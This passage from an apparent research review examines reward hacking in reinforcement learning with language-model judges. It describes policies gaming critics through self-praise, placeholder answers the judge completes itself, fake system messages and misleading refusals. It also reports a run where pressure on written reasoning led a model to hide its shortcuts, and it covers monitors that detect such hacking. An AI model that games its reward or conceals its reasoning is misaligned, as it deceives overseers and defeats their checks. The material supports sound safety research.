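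Fixing one of the critic's flaws may not delay exploitation for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and the policy found another exploit in all four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the policy's original first exploit, the next exploit began only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none.

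### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The researchers split the problems into a hard set, which the untrained policy solved 16.6% of the time on average, and an easy set, which it solved 76.1% of the time. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in which set they used. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in the other five it exploited the judge on neither set. Some patterns didn't spread on the easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

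GRPO's formula explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, and an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0. The average reward is $q$. The software used here computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

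An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight accepted ($q$ = 1/8), and 0.54 if six are accepted ($q$ = 3/4). On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only accepted answer in its group, so each success changes the policy far more than it would on an easy problem. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

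A smaller advantage would only slow exploitation down, however. To see why it didn't happen at all on easy problems, one also has to count the exploits that the judge rejects, which get a negative advantage. The average advantage of a pattern, over both outcomes, is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

If the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time, the expression is +0.96 on hard problems, where $q$ might be 0.21, and −0.08 on easy problems, where $q$ might be 0.64. Training therefore slowly removes the pattern on easy problems. The sign differs because the judge accepts the pattern more often than an honest attempt at a problem the policy usually fails, but less often than an honest attempt at one it usually solves.

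Multiplying this expression by the pattern's frequency gave a slightly better predictor than exposure, scoring 0.993 compared with 0.974. It also explains the one wrong prediction in the repaired runs, where exposure had predicted the fake system message. The judge accepted that pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage over an ordinary answer.

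The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for supporters of critics, who recommend them particularly for groups in which every answer fails. If the critic wrongly accepts one answer in such a group, that answer gets the largest possible advantage.

### How far the exposure result applies

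The main caveat is that the patterns were planted. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about one-seventieth that of any pattern exploited first. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which exploit spreads first when a policy can readily find several, but give little idea of how often a policy would find one on its own.

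Policies do sometimes find exploits that nobody planted. The policy trained by Zhao and colleagues collapsed into answering with openers such as "Thought process:". Many ordinary answers begin with such a phrase, so the policy may only have had to learn to stop early. Developers can also plant exploits unintentionally. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which hacked solutions made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data, and the hacking returned during reinforcement learning.

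The evidence also comes from one small policy, and an audit of known patterns can't detect an exploit that nobody has thought of. The judges gave one verdict per answer, so the experiments did not test rewards for separate steps. The same arithmetic suggests that a policy could learn exploits sooner with step rewards. If each of the 256 answers has ten steps, and 2% of steps follow a pattern that the critic accepts 60% of the time, the policy collects about 31 rewarded examples per training step instead of three. Each example would usually affect only part of an answer, so the policy might need more of them to form a habit.

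### Biases that accompany real answers

In these experiments, the policy outputs an exploit instead of an answer. On open-ended tasks, a policy can also write a real answer and add something the judge is biased toward. Wang and colleagues, whose bonus for self-praise lowered a policy's medical score, built the CHERRL test environment to study this second kind of exploit. Each run gave a bonus for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed output format.

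Because they recorded the rubric score separately from the bonus, they could tell when hacking started. They defined the start as the first training step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of high-scoring answers had each passed a threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

To explain the differences in timing, they checked whether the feature tended to appear in good answers (those with a rubric score above 0.5) or bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a bad one. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If 10% of bad answers praise themselves, for example, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of good answers do.

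| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Features with low odds ratios generally took longer to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers becomes more common as the policy learns to write good answers, even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so the rubric score discouraged it while the bonus rewarded it. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 did not alter the overall relationship.

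Six runs is a small sample, and the features may differ in other ways. In the two runs without hacking, the policy probably seldom wrote the feature, which suggests that frequency matters, as exposure would also predict. Unlike exposure, the odds ratio also reflects whether the rest of the reward helps or hinders the exploit.

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% in the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked the untrained policy to use each feature, it managed the format in only 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the others. A policy can therefore be slow to exploit a flaw simply because it is bad at writing what the judge rewards.

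### What the biases cost

The bonuses also harmed the policies' results on benchmarks for the tasks they had trained on, IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for medical questions.

| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| Bonus for blessings | no hacking | 43.2 |
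| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On instruction following, all three hacked policies ended up worse than the untrained model. On medical questions, the bonuses for words and blessings cancelled much of the gain from training, but only the bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than before training. Policies exploited self-praise last on both tasks, and it did the most damage, so a short trial run could miss this bias.

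A benchmark with its own language-model judge may not reveal the problem either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general questions, the policy trained on instructions with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained on the rubric score alone. The benchmark's judge may have rewarded the same features as the biased judge in training.

### Finding hacking in the training log

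In ordinary training, nobody has a separate record of the bonus, so Wang and colleagues built a detector that works without one. The detector is a language-model agent that reads a log of prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares answers from early and late in training and looks for a feature that has become more common. It then uses code to measure how often the feature appears and narrows down when the increase began. If it can't confirm any suspected feature, it raises no alarm.

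With Qwen3.5-plus as its underlying model, the detector found the hacking in all six runs and was off by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the fixed-format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. The format had spread so slowly that different thresholds dated the hacking anywhere from step 301 to step 443. In the other five runs, the detector was off by between 4 and 16 steps.

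General coding agents did less well on the same logs. The best of four versions of Claude Code, one running a Qwen model, was off by 33 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that checked each training step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving them the scores didn't help. Self-praise can look harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when thousands of answers start to include it.

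All six runs contained hacking, with one known bias in each, so these figures measure how well the detector estimates when an exploit began. They don't show how often it would raise a false alarm or how well it would work with several biases at once.

### An answer that the judge completed itself

A policy can also exploit a judge's ability to write. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy to propose research ideas. The policy received a research question from a published paper. The judge received the question, the paper's abstract and the proposed idea, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the method in the abstract and 0 otherwise.

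The policy learned to write placeholders such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. When the judge reasoned about such an answer, it used the abstract it had been given to fill in the missing idea. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave the policy full reward. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, then rose sharply and was close to 1.0 by epoch 11.

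The judge's errors came from two features that usually help it, access to a reference and room to reason before its verdict. A list of flattering phrases or favourite words would not have covered this exploit, because the placeholder has no quality that the judge prefers. The policy's prompt may also have contributed to the exploit. The version that Salimi and colleagues published includes a template with bracketed text where the idea should go, so the policy had a placeholder to copy.

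The researchers discovered the exploit by reading answers that had earned a reward of 1. They instructed the judge to end the discussion if it found a placeholder and not to invent an idea. They also replaced the single judge with three language-model agents, two that debate the match and one that decides. On 177 examples labeled by seven experts, 85% of the ideas accepted by the single judge were real matches, compared with 100% for the three agents.

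The three agents accepted no false matches, but they recognised only 30% of the real ones. Salimi and colleagues tolerated this because a missed match only withholds a reward, while a false match gives the policy something to exploit. Perfect precision on this test is limited evidence, because with 30% recall the agents can have accepted at most 53 of the 177 ideas, too few to rule out an error rate of one in 20 or 30. The examples also came from earlier training runs, and a policy trained against the new judge may find exploits that no earlier policy used.

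### Penalties on written reasoning

Many critics in this field read the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer. If such a critic penalises a policy for writing about a shortcut, the policy can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

Google found an example of the second outcome in a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce a released model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

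If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 later for every 100 at the start. On that assumption, the number of hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Its use of hacking-related words fell much more steeply, so it was probably also discussing the hacks it still mentioned more briefly or in milder terms.

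In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. The passage Cheng quotes doesn't specify the source of that pressure. It could have been a language-model critic or a simple rule, and either would create the same incentive. At the beginning, the model already left about one in nine of its hacks unmentioned, so training only had to make this more common.

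## Whether the critic must be as strong as the policy

Many of these exploits worked because the critic missed something that a more capable model would probably have caught. But a stronger critic takes more compute, and a developer training the most capable policy available has no stronger model to use as the critic.

A critic's strength can mean its capability, its accuracy or its resistance. Capability is how well the critic can do the kind of task it judges, and researchers often use parameter count as a rough guide to it. Accuracy is how well the critic separates good answers from bad ones among those the policy currently produces. Resistance is how much of that accuracy the critic keeps after the policy has trained to score well with it. A developer can look up a model's capability and measure its accuracy on a sample of answers, but can learn its resistance only by training a policy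 against it.

How well a model judges can depend on how its verdicts are obtained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B judge whether answers to science questions met particular criteria. Its written verdicts scored 0.443 for agreement with GPT-4o (on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). The score was 0.835 when a small trained classifier read the verdicts from the model's internal activations instead. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee resistance to exploitation, since one of the most accurate judges that Lyu and colleagues tested was among the easiest to exploit.

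In early work from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation. The size of the policy seemed to matter less. A policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though they noted that this contradicted some of their other findings.

### Judges that see only the solution

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested two explanations of why policies exploit some judges more than others. Under the "gap account", a judge is vulnerable when it is not far enough ahead of the policy, so developers would need a better judge each time the policy improved. Under the "judge account", how well a judge resists exploitation depends on its own quality.

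Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Wang paired them with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Each judge received a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and had to give an immediate "Yes" or "No" on whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

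Before training, Wang measured each judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers as an AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. During training, Wang tracked how much of the judge's ability to reject wrong answers the policy had overcome:

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

Here FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is its rate before training. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge at first accepted 22% of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers and later 54%. Its false-positive rate had risen by 0.32 out of a possible 0.78, so $h$ was 0.41. In the table, accuracy is the share of 200 test problems that the policy solved. Before training, it was 33% for the 0.5B policy and 61% for the 1.5B policy.

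| Policy | Judge | AUC before training | Step at which $h$ reached 0.3 | $h$ in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
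| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |

Policies generally fooled more accurate judges less deeply. The rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the later value of $h$ was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, policies also fooled the larger judge less deeply, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the 0.5B policy, judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85, and the 7B OLMo model did no better than the 3B Qwen model.

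Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the gap account. In the first, the 0.5B policy was paired with a judge 6.3 times its size, and the 1.5B policy with a judge 4.9 times its size. If the gap determined how long a policy takes to fool its judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy. Instead, $h$ reached 0.5 at about step 26 for the 0.5B policy and step 90 for the 1.5B policy. In the second comparison, the judges were 3.1 and 2.0 times the size of their policies, and the policy with the larger gap again fooled its judge sooner, at about step 19 compared with step 37.

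Both results count against the gap account, but Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings cannot formally separate it from the judge account. Wang measures the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, with both converted to log-odds. Because there were only two policies, the gap is just the converted AUC shifted by one of two constants, so the two measures overlap heavily. The gap's correlation with the later value of $h$ was −0.30, which is weaker than −0.69, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations extends to zero.

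Only one judge, Qwen3 0.6B, was smaller than its policy. The 1.5B policy fooled this judge about as quickly and as much as a judge of the policy's own size, so using the smaller judge did no measurable extra harm. This is a weak test, because $h$ was already close to its maximum with both judges, and the 0.6B model solved nearly as many problems as the policy did (58.5% compared with 61%). Wang cites an experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) in which the judge was weaker than the policy and weakening it further made hacking faster.

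A critic's accuracy only roughly predicts how many steps the policy needs to fool it. The 0.6B model and Llama 3.2 3B had almost the same AUC with the same policy, but the policy fooled the 0.6B model in about half as many steps.

A better judge mostly limited the damage. None of the 12 pairings raised test accuracy by more than four percentage points at any evaluation, and a gain that small could be chance. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2, which could also be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. The wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary solutions but contained a mistake. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

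These judges had no reference answer or rubric and could not recalculate anything before giving a verdict. The findings may not carry over to critics that reason in writing, or to judges fine-tuned to check answers, such as the one that policies exploited in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

### A larger model to imitate

Capability also helped in a simpler kind of scoring. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward each token a policy writes with the log-probability that a second language model, which they call a verifier, assigns to it. The verifier writes no critique and gives no verdict. The policy earns more reward for text that the verifier would have been likely to write.

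With the whole answer as the unit, the expected reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi\big)-H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier and $H$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. The policy can raise the reward by becoming more like the verifier or by making its answers less varied. The token-level version used in training follows this formula only approximately.

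Gorbett and Shirazi trained a 0.5B Qwen2.5 policy separately with each of eight verifiers, then had two large language models compare each trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. With the largest verifier, a Gemma model of about 4 billion parameters, the trained policy won 70.0% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With a verifier whose weights were random, it won 55.8%, less than with any real verifier. The win rate generally rose with the verifier's size, though not at every step, and moving to a larger verifier within the Qwen family brought no further gain.

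This method uses the verifier's own writing as the standard of quality, so a verifier that writes better sets a better target for the policy. This is closer to imitation than to judgement, and it provides little evidence about how strong a critic must be when it applies someone else's standard.

### Judges that are given clear criteria

A rubric can supply that standard, and judges that work from one seem to need less capability. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answers questions and writes a rubric for each one, and a frozen judge scores the answers against it. Training rewards the model for rubrics that lead the judge to score the model's recent answers above its older ones, which the method assumes are worse.

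Li and colleagues repeated the training with judges of six sizes. The table shows each resulting policy's average score across 12 benchmarks, and how often each judge, using the rubrics trained with it, picked the better answer on RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Policy's average score | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 67.9% | 22.1% |
| 1.7B | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| 4B | 66.5% | 61.6% |
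| 8B | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 14B | 69.0% | 67.6% |
| 32B | 67.7% | 66.5% |

The judges' accuracy tripled from the smallest model to the 14B model, but the policies' scores showed no trend. The policy trained with the 1.7B judge scored highest, but only 0.3 points above the one trained with the 14B judge. Most of its lead over the policy trained with the 4B judge came from two programming tests, so the order of the middle rows probably means little. Li and colleagues had also compared their other settings using the 1.7B judge, which may have favoured it slightly. Many of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the policies could not have earned these scores merely by producing responses that a judge rates highly.

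All six runs used the same training data and starting policy, but the rubrics differed because each judge trained its own rubric writer. The criteria could therefore adapt to what that judge was able to apply. With the 1.7B judge, they became much more concrete. Bare labels such as "clarity" fell from 21.9% of criteria when an untrained model wrote them to 0.3% by the end of training, and the share of criteria that contained a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a geometry problem, the rubric put most of its weight on whether the answer gave the maximum area as 144, which a small model can check without being able to solve the problem.

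Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges may handle vague criteria better and so put less pressure on the rubric writer to be precise. The experiment can't confirm this, because the judge and the rubrics changed together.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy three times with the same questions, rubrics and settings, changing only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the results.

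| Judge in training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The policy trained with Sonnet did no better than the other two on any test, even though Sonnet was also grading it. This may be partly because Sonnet rewarded longer answers, and more of that policy's answers hit the length limit.

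Zhang and colleagues made their criteria as explicit as they could. They prefer a criterion such as "explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding" to one that asks for a scientifically accurate explanation, because the judge then only has to check for the stated content. Four other judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more closely on explicit criteria than on vague ones (average kappa 0.72 versus 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were vague.

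The results do not show that a judge weaker than the policy is good enough, because the smallest judge was as large as the policy. The 32B judge also used rubrics written by a stronger model, Qwen3-235B, which drew on answers from four capable models, so the rubrics already contained much of the knowledge needed for grading.

### The small probe that beat larger ones

Xie and colleagues tested critics smaller than the policy. Their best critic was a probe, a frozen language model with a small classifier attached. The model takes the question, the answer and one criterion as input, and the classifier turns its internal activations into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. The reward is a weighted average of these probabilities over all the criteria. They trained the classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts for 500 answers, which cost about $2.43.

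They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on science questions, changing only the critic from run to run. GPT-4o graded the finished policies against the rubrics.

| Critic | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
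| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing its verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the 1.7B probe produced a better policy than training with the 8B critic that wrote out its verdicts, and judging took less than a tenth of the time. The comparison is biased toward the probe, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the policies. In a blind check, human raters preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases. This supports the claim that the probe improved the policy, but not that it did so more than the 8B critic.

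The comparison between probes is stronger evidence, since all four learned from GPT-4o. The larger probes agreed with GPT-4o more closely on fixed answers, yet the 4B and 8B probes trained worse policies than the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that this happened because the larger probes gave many of the policy's answers scores near the limit of the scale. The scores within a group were then too similar for GRPO to learn much from comparing them.

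### Why an accurate critic can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be extremely slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal rewards, however accurately it ranks them. The spread of those rewards, called the reward variance, depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that gives one policy's answers clearly different rewards may give another's nearly equal ones.

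Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score. In the following example, a "flat" critic ranks four answers correctly but gives them nearly the same score, while a "spread" critic swaps the middle two but uses most of the scale. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the critic's average score.

| Answer | Gold reward | Flat critic's score | Advantage | Spread critic's score | Advantage |
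|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.81 | +0.01 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Suppose the policy writes each of the four answers a quarter of the time. A small update then raises the average gold reward in proportion to the sum, over the four answers, of the advantage times the difference between the answer's gold reward and the average of 0.5. This sum is 0.018 for the flat critic and 0.30 for the spread critic, so the gold reward at first rises about 17 times as fast with the spread critic, even though it is less accurate.

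GRPO changes this comparison because it divides by the standard deviation. The flat critic's advantages become +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and it now teaches slightly faster than the spread critic. But the division also magnifies any noise in the scores. Suppose both critics score answer A 0.03 too low and answer D 0.03 too high:

| Answer | Flat critic's score | GRPO advantage | Spread critic's score | GRPO advantage |
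|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | −1.00 | 0.87 | +1.37 |
| B | 0.81 | +1.00 | 0.40 | −0.37 |
| C | 0.79 | −1.00 | 0.60 | +0.37 |
| D | 0.81 | +1.00 | 0.13 | −1.37 |

The flat critic now makes the best answer less likely and the worst answer more likely, while the spread critic's advantages barely change. Low variance in a critic's scores often makes GRPO's updates noisy.

A bad rubric can give every answer the same score, whichever judge applies it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a language model narrowed a user's question about safe testosterone levels to what a particular medical guideline said. The resulting rubric had six criteria, and all four sampled answers failed every one. Another rewrite of the question described an athlete's test results and asked for an assessment, and ten of its 13 criteria separated the answers. The researchers also kept only questions on which the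 starting policy passed between 20% and 50% of the checks. Without this filter, the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell by 6.8 points, about as much as the gain from training in their main experiment.

High variance does not prevent exploitation, though. A critic that gives full marks to one kind of bad answer and low marks to everything else produces scores with high variance, and the policy will quickly learn to produce that kind of answer.

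### Strong judges that a small policy misled

Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, long enough for exploits to develop. Their judges that graded without reasoning first had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, hacking generally began later and the policy reached a higher gold reward beforehand, but every policy had hacked its judge by the end of training. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the hacking.

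Judges with nearly identical accuracy can differ greatly in how well they resist reward hacking. Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, the large model that supplied the gold reward. A 14B judge that used rubrics but didn't reason scored 89.72, and an 8B judge that reasoned scored 89.34. Policies trained with the 14B judge hacked it, while those trained with the 8B judge kept earning higher gold rewards. Two 4B reasoning judges also had similar scores. The one that scored 85.10 had learned only from whether its grades were correct, while the one that scored 85.94 had first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Only policies trained with the second of these did well by the gold reward.

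The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens before grading. Hacking was worst with the shortest reasoning, and training against the judge with the longest reasoning produced the best policies, as measured by the gold reward.

Those high gold rewards did not mean the answers were good, however. Llama 3.1 8B learned to write misleading refusals for a 4B judge, and these also worked on models far stronger than either. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about this kind of output, but it was still misled. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4.1, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, also came close to o3 on the hard prompts.

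The policy trained against a small judge that had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, not against gpt-oss-120b itself. This may be why outputs that fooled the small judge also fooled gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't explain why they fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training. The two other policies, both Qwen models, did not reach the same level, so the finding shows that a small policy can mislead much stronger judges, but not that it usually will. The gold reward rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then climbed quickly, so a run of a few hundred steps would have ended before the climb.

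### Whether exploits carry over to stronger judges

Other exploits did work less well against a stronger model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to predict the next thing a person would say in an everyday conversation. The judge was the same model before training. It scored how similar the policy's reply was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it covered.

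On ordinary replies, this judge looked adequate, since both of its scores had a correlation of more than 0.5 with those of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. During training, the scores it gave rose steadily, reaching about 1.8 out of 2 when the policy reasoned before replying. But the policy got worse at predicting people's real replies. The average log-probability it gave them fell from −3.56 before training to −4.4 when it was trained without reasoning and −10.2 when it was trained with reasoning. In blind comparisons with the real replies, human raters never preferred the judge-trained policies' replies, whereas the untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%.

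The policies had learned to write overlong replies, repeat what the other person had said, and offer several alternative lines in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues report that all three exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, though they give no figures. They did not train against that model because of the cost, so it is unknown whether a policy would have found other ways to exploit it.

Wang measured a similar effect by giving Llama 3.2 3B the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled Llama, with $h$ at 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges fooled Llama somewhat more, with $h$ from 0.07 to 0.36, although the scoring code had misread some correct answers from the 7B runs as wrong. A policy trained against a weak judge can exploit mistakes specific to that judge, while one trained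 against a better judge may have to find mistakes that other models also make. If so, a second model from another family is most useful for catching exploits when the training judge is weak.

### How much the critic has to work out

The results conflict less once one looks at what each critic had to know for itself.

| Study | Policy | Critics compared | Source of the standard | Effect of a larger critic |
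|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 0.5B, 1.5B | 0.6B to 8B | The judge's own check of the solution | Less hacking within a family |
| Gorbett and Shirazi | 0.5B | 0.27B to about 4B | The verifier's own writing | Generally better policies |
| Li and colleagues | 8B | 0.6B to 32B | Rubrics adapted to each judge | No trend |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32B | 32B, 235B, Sonnet 4.6 | Fixed, explicit rubrics | Little difference |
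| Xie and colleagues | 4B | Probes of 0.6B to 8B | Rubrics and GPT-4o's labels | Best at 1.7B |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B | 1.7B to 14B, without reasoning | Grades from gpt-oss-120b | Later hacking, but no escape |

Judging whether a solution is correct can take as much skill as solving the problem, but checking whether it contains the number 144 takes very little. The judge's capability therefore seems to matter most when the criteria leave it a lot to work out. This would explain why Wang's small judges failed within a few dozen steps, while the 1.7B judge in *EvoLM* was good enough for a policy nearly five times its size.

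The knowledge still has to come from somewhere. In two of the studies that favour modest critics, a stronger model supplied it in advance, through the rubrics in one and the classifier's labels in the other. *EvoLM* is the exception, because the policy wrote its own rubrics. But if the policy puts a wrong answer into a rubric, a judge that applies the rubric faithfully will reward that answer, and a small judge is less likely to notice. (The weak critics of Jin and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by offering suggestions that a stronger policy could work out for itself.)

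Clear criteria alone do not seem to make a judge resistant to hacking. The 14B judge with rubrics was among the most accurate that Liu and colleagues tested, but policies still hacked it. Accurate scoring models without rubrics can fail too. Li and colleagues trained a policy with a Skywork reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, almost twice their 1.7B judge's score, but the policy averaged only 59.7% on the 12 benchmarks, the lowest result in their main comparison. When Zhang and colleagues used a Skywork model, their policy's answers grew so long that its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8, although a length penalty brought it back to 71.4.

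The length of training may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared their judges over only 60 steps, and Li and colleagues updated their policies for about 500. The number of answers per step differs between experiments, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but neither study ran long enough to rule out a late change like the one Liu and colleagues saw after step 700. None of the studies varied both the precision of the rubric and the strength of the judge over a long run, which would test this explanation directly. The largest policy had 32 billion parameters, and its judges were at least as large, so these studies don't show whether a small judge with a clear rubric could supervise a policy near the frontier.

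## Whether the critic should be trained alongside the policy

Developers can keep training the critic they have instead of looking for a stronger one. Most of the critics described so far stayed frozen while the policy changed, so the policy could move towards answers the critic had never learned to assess. Cao and colleagues expected this to become a problem for RELC's frozen critic, and the fixed process reward model in PURE ended up rewarding answers such as "Thank you".

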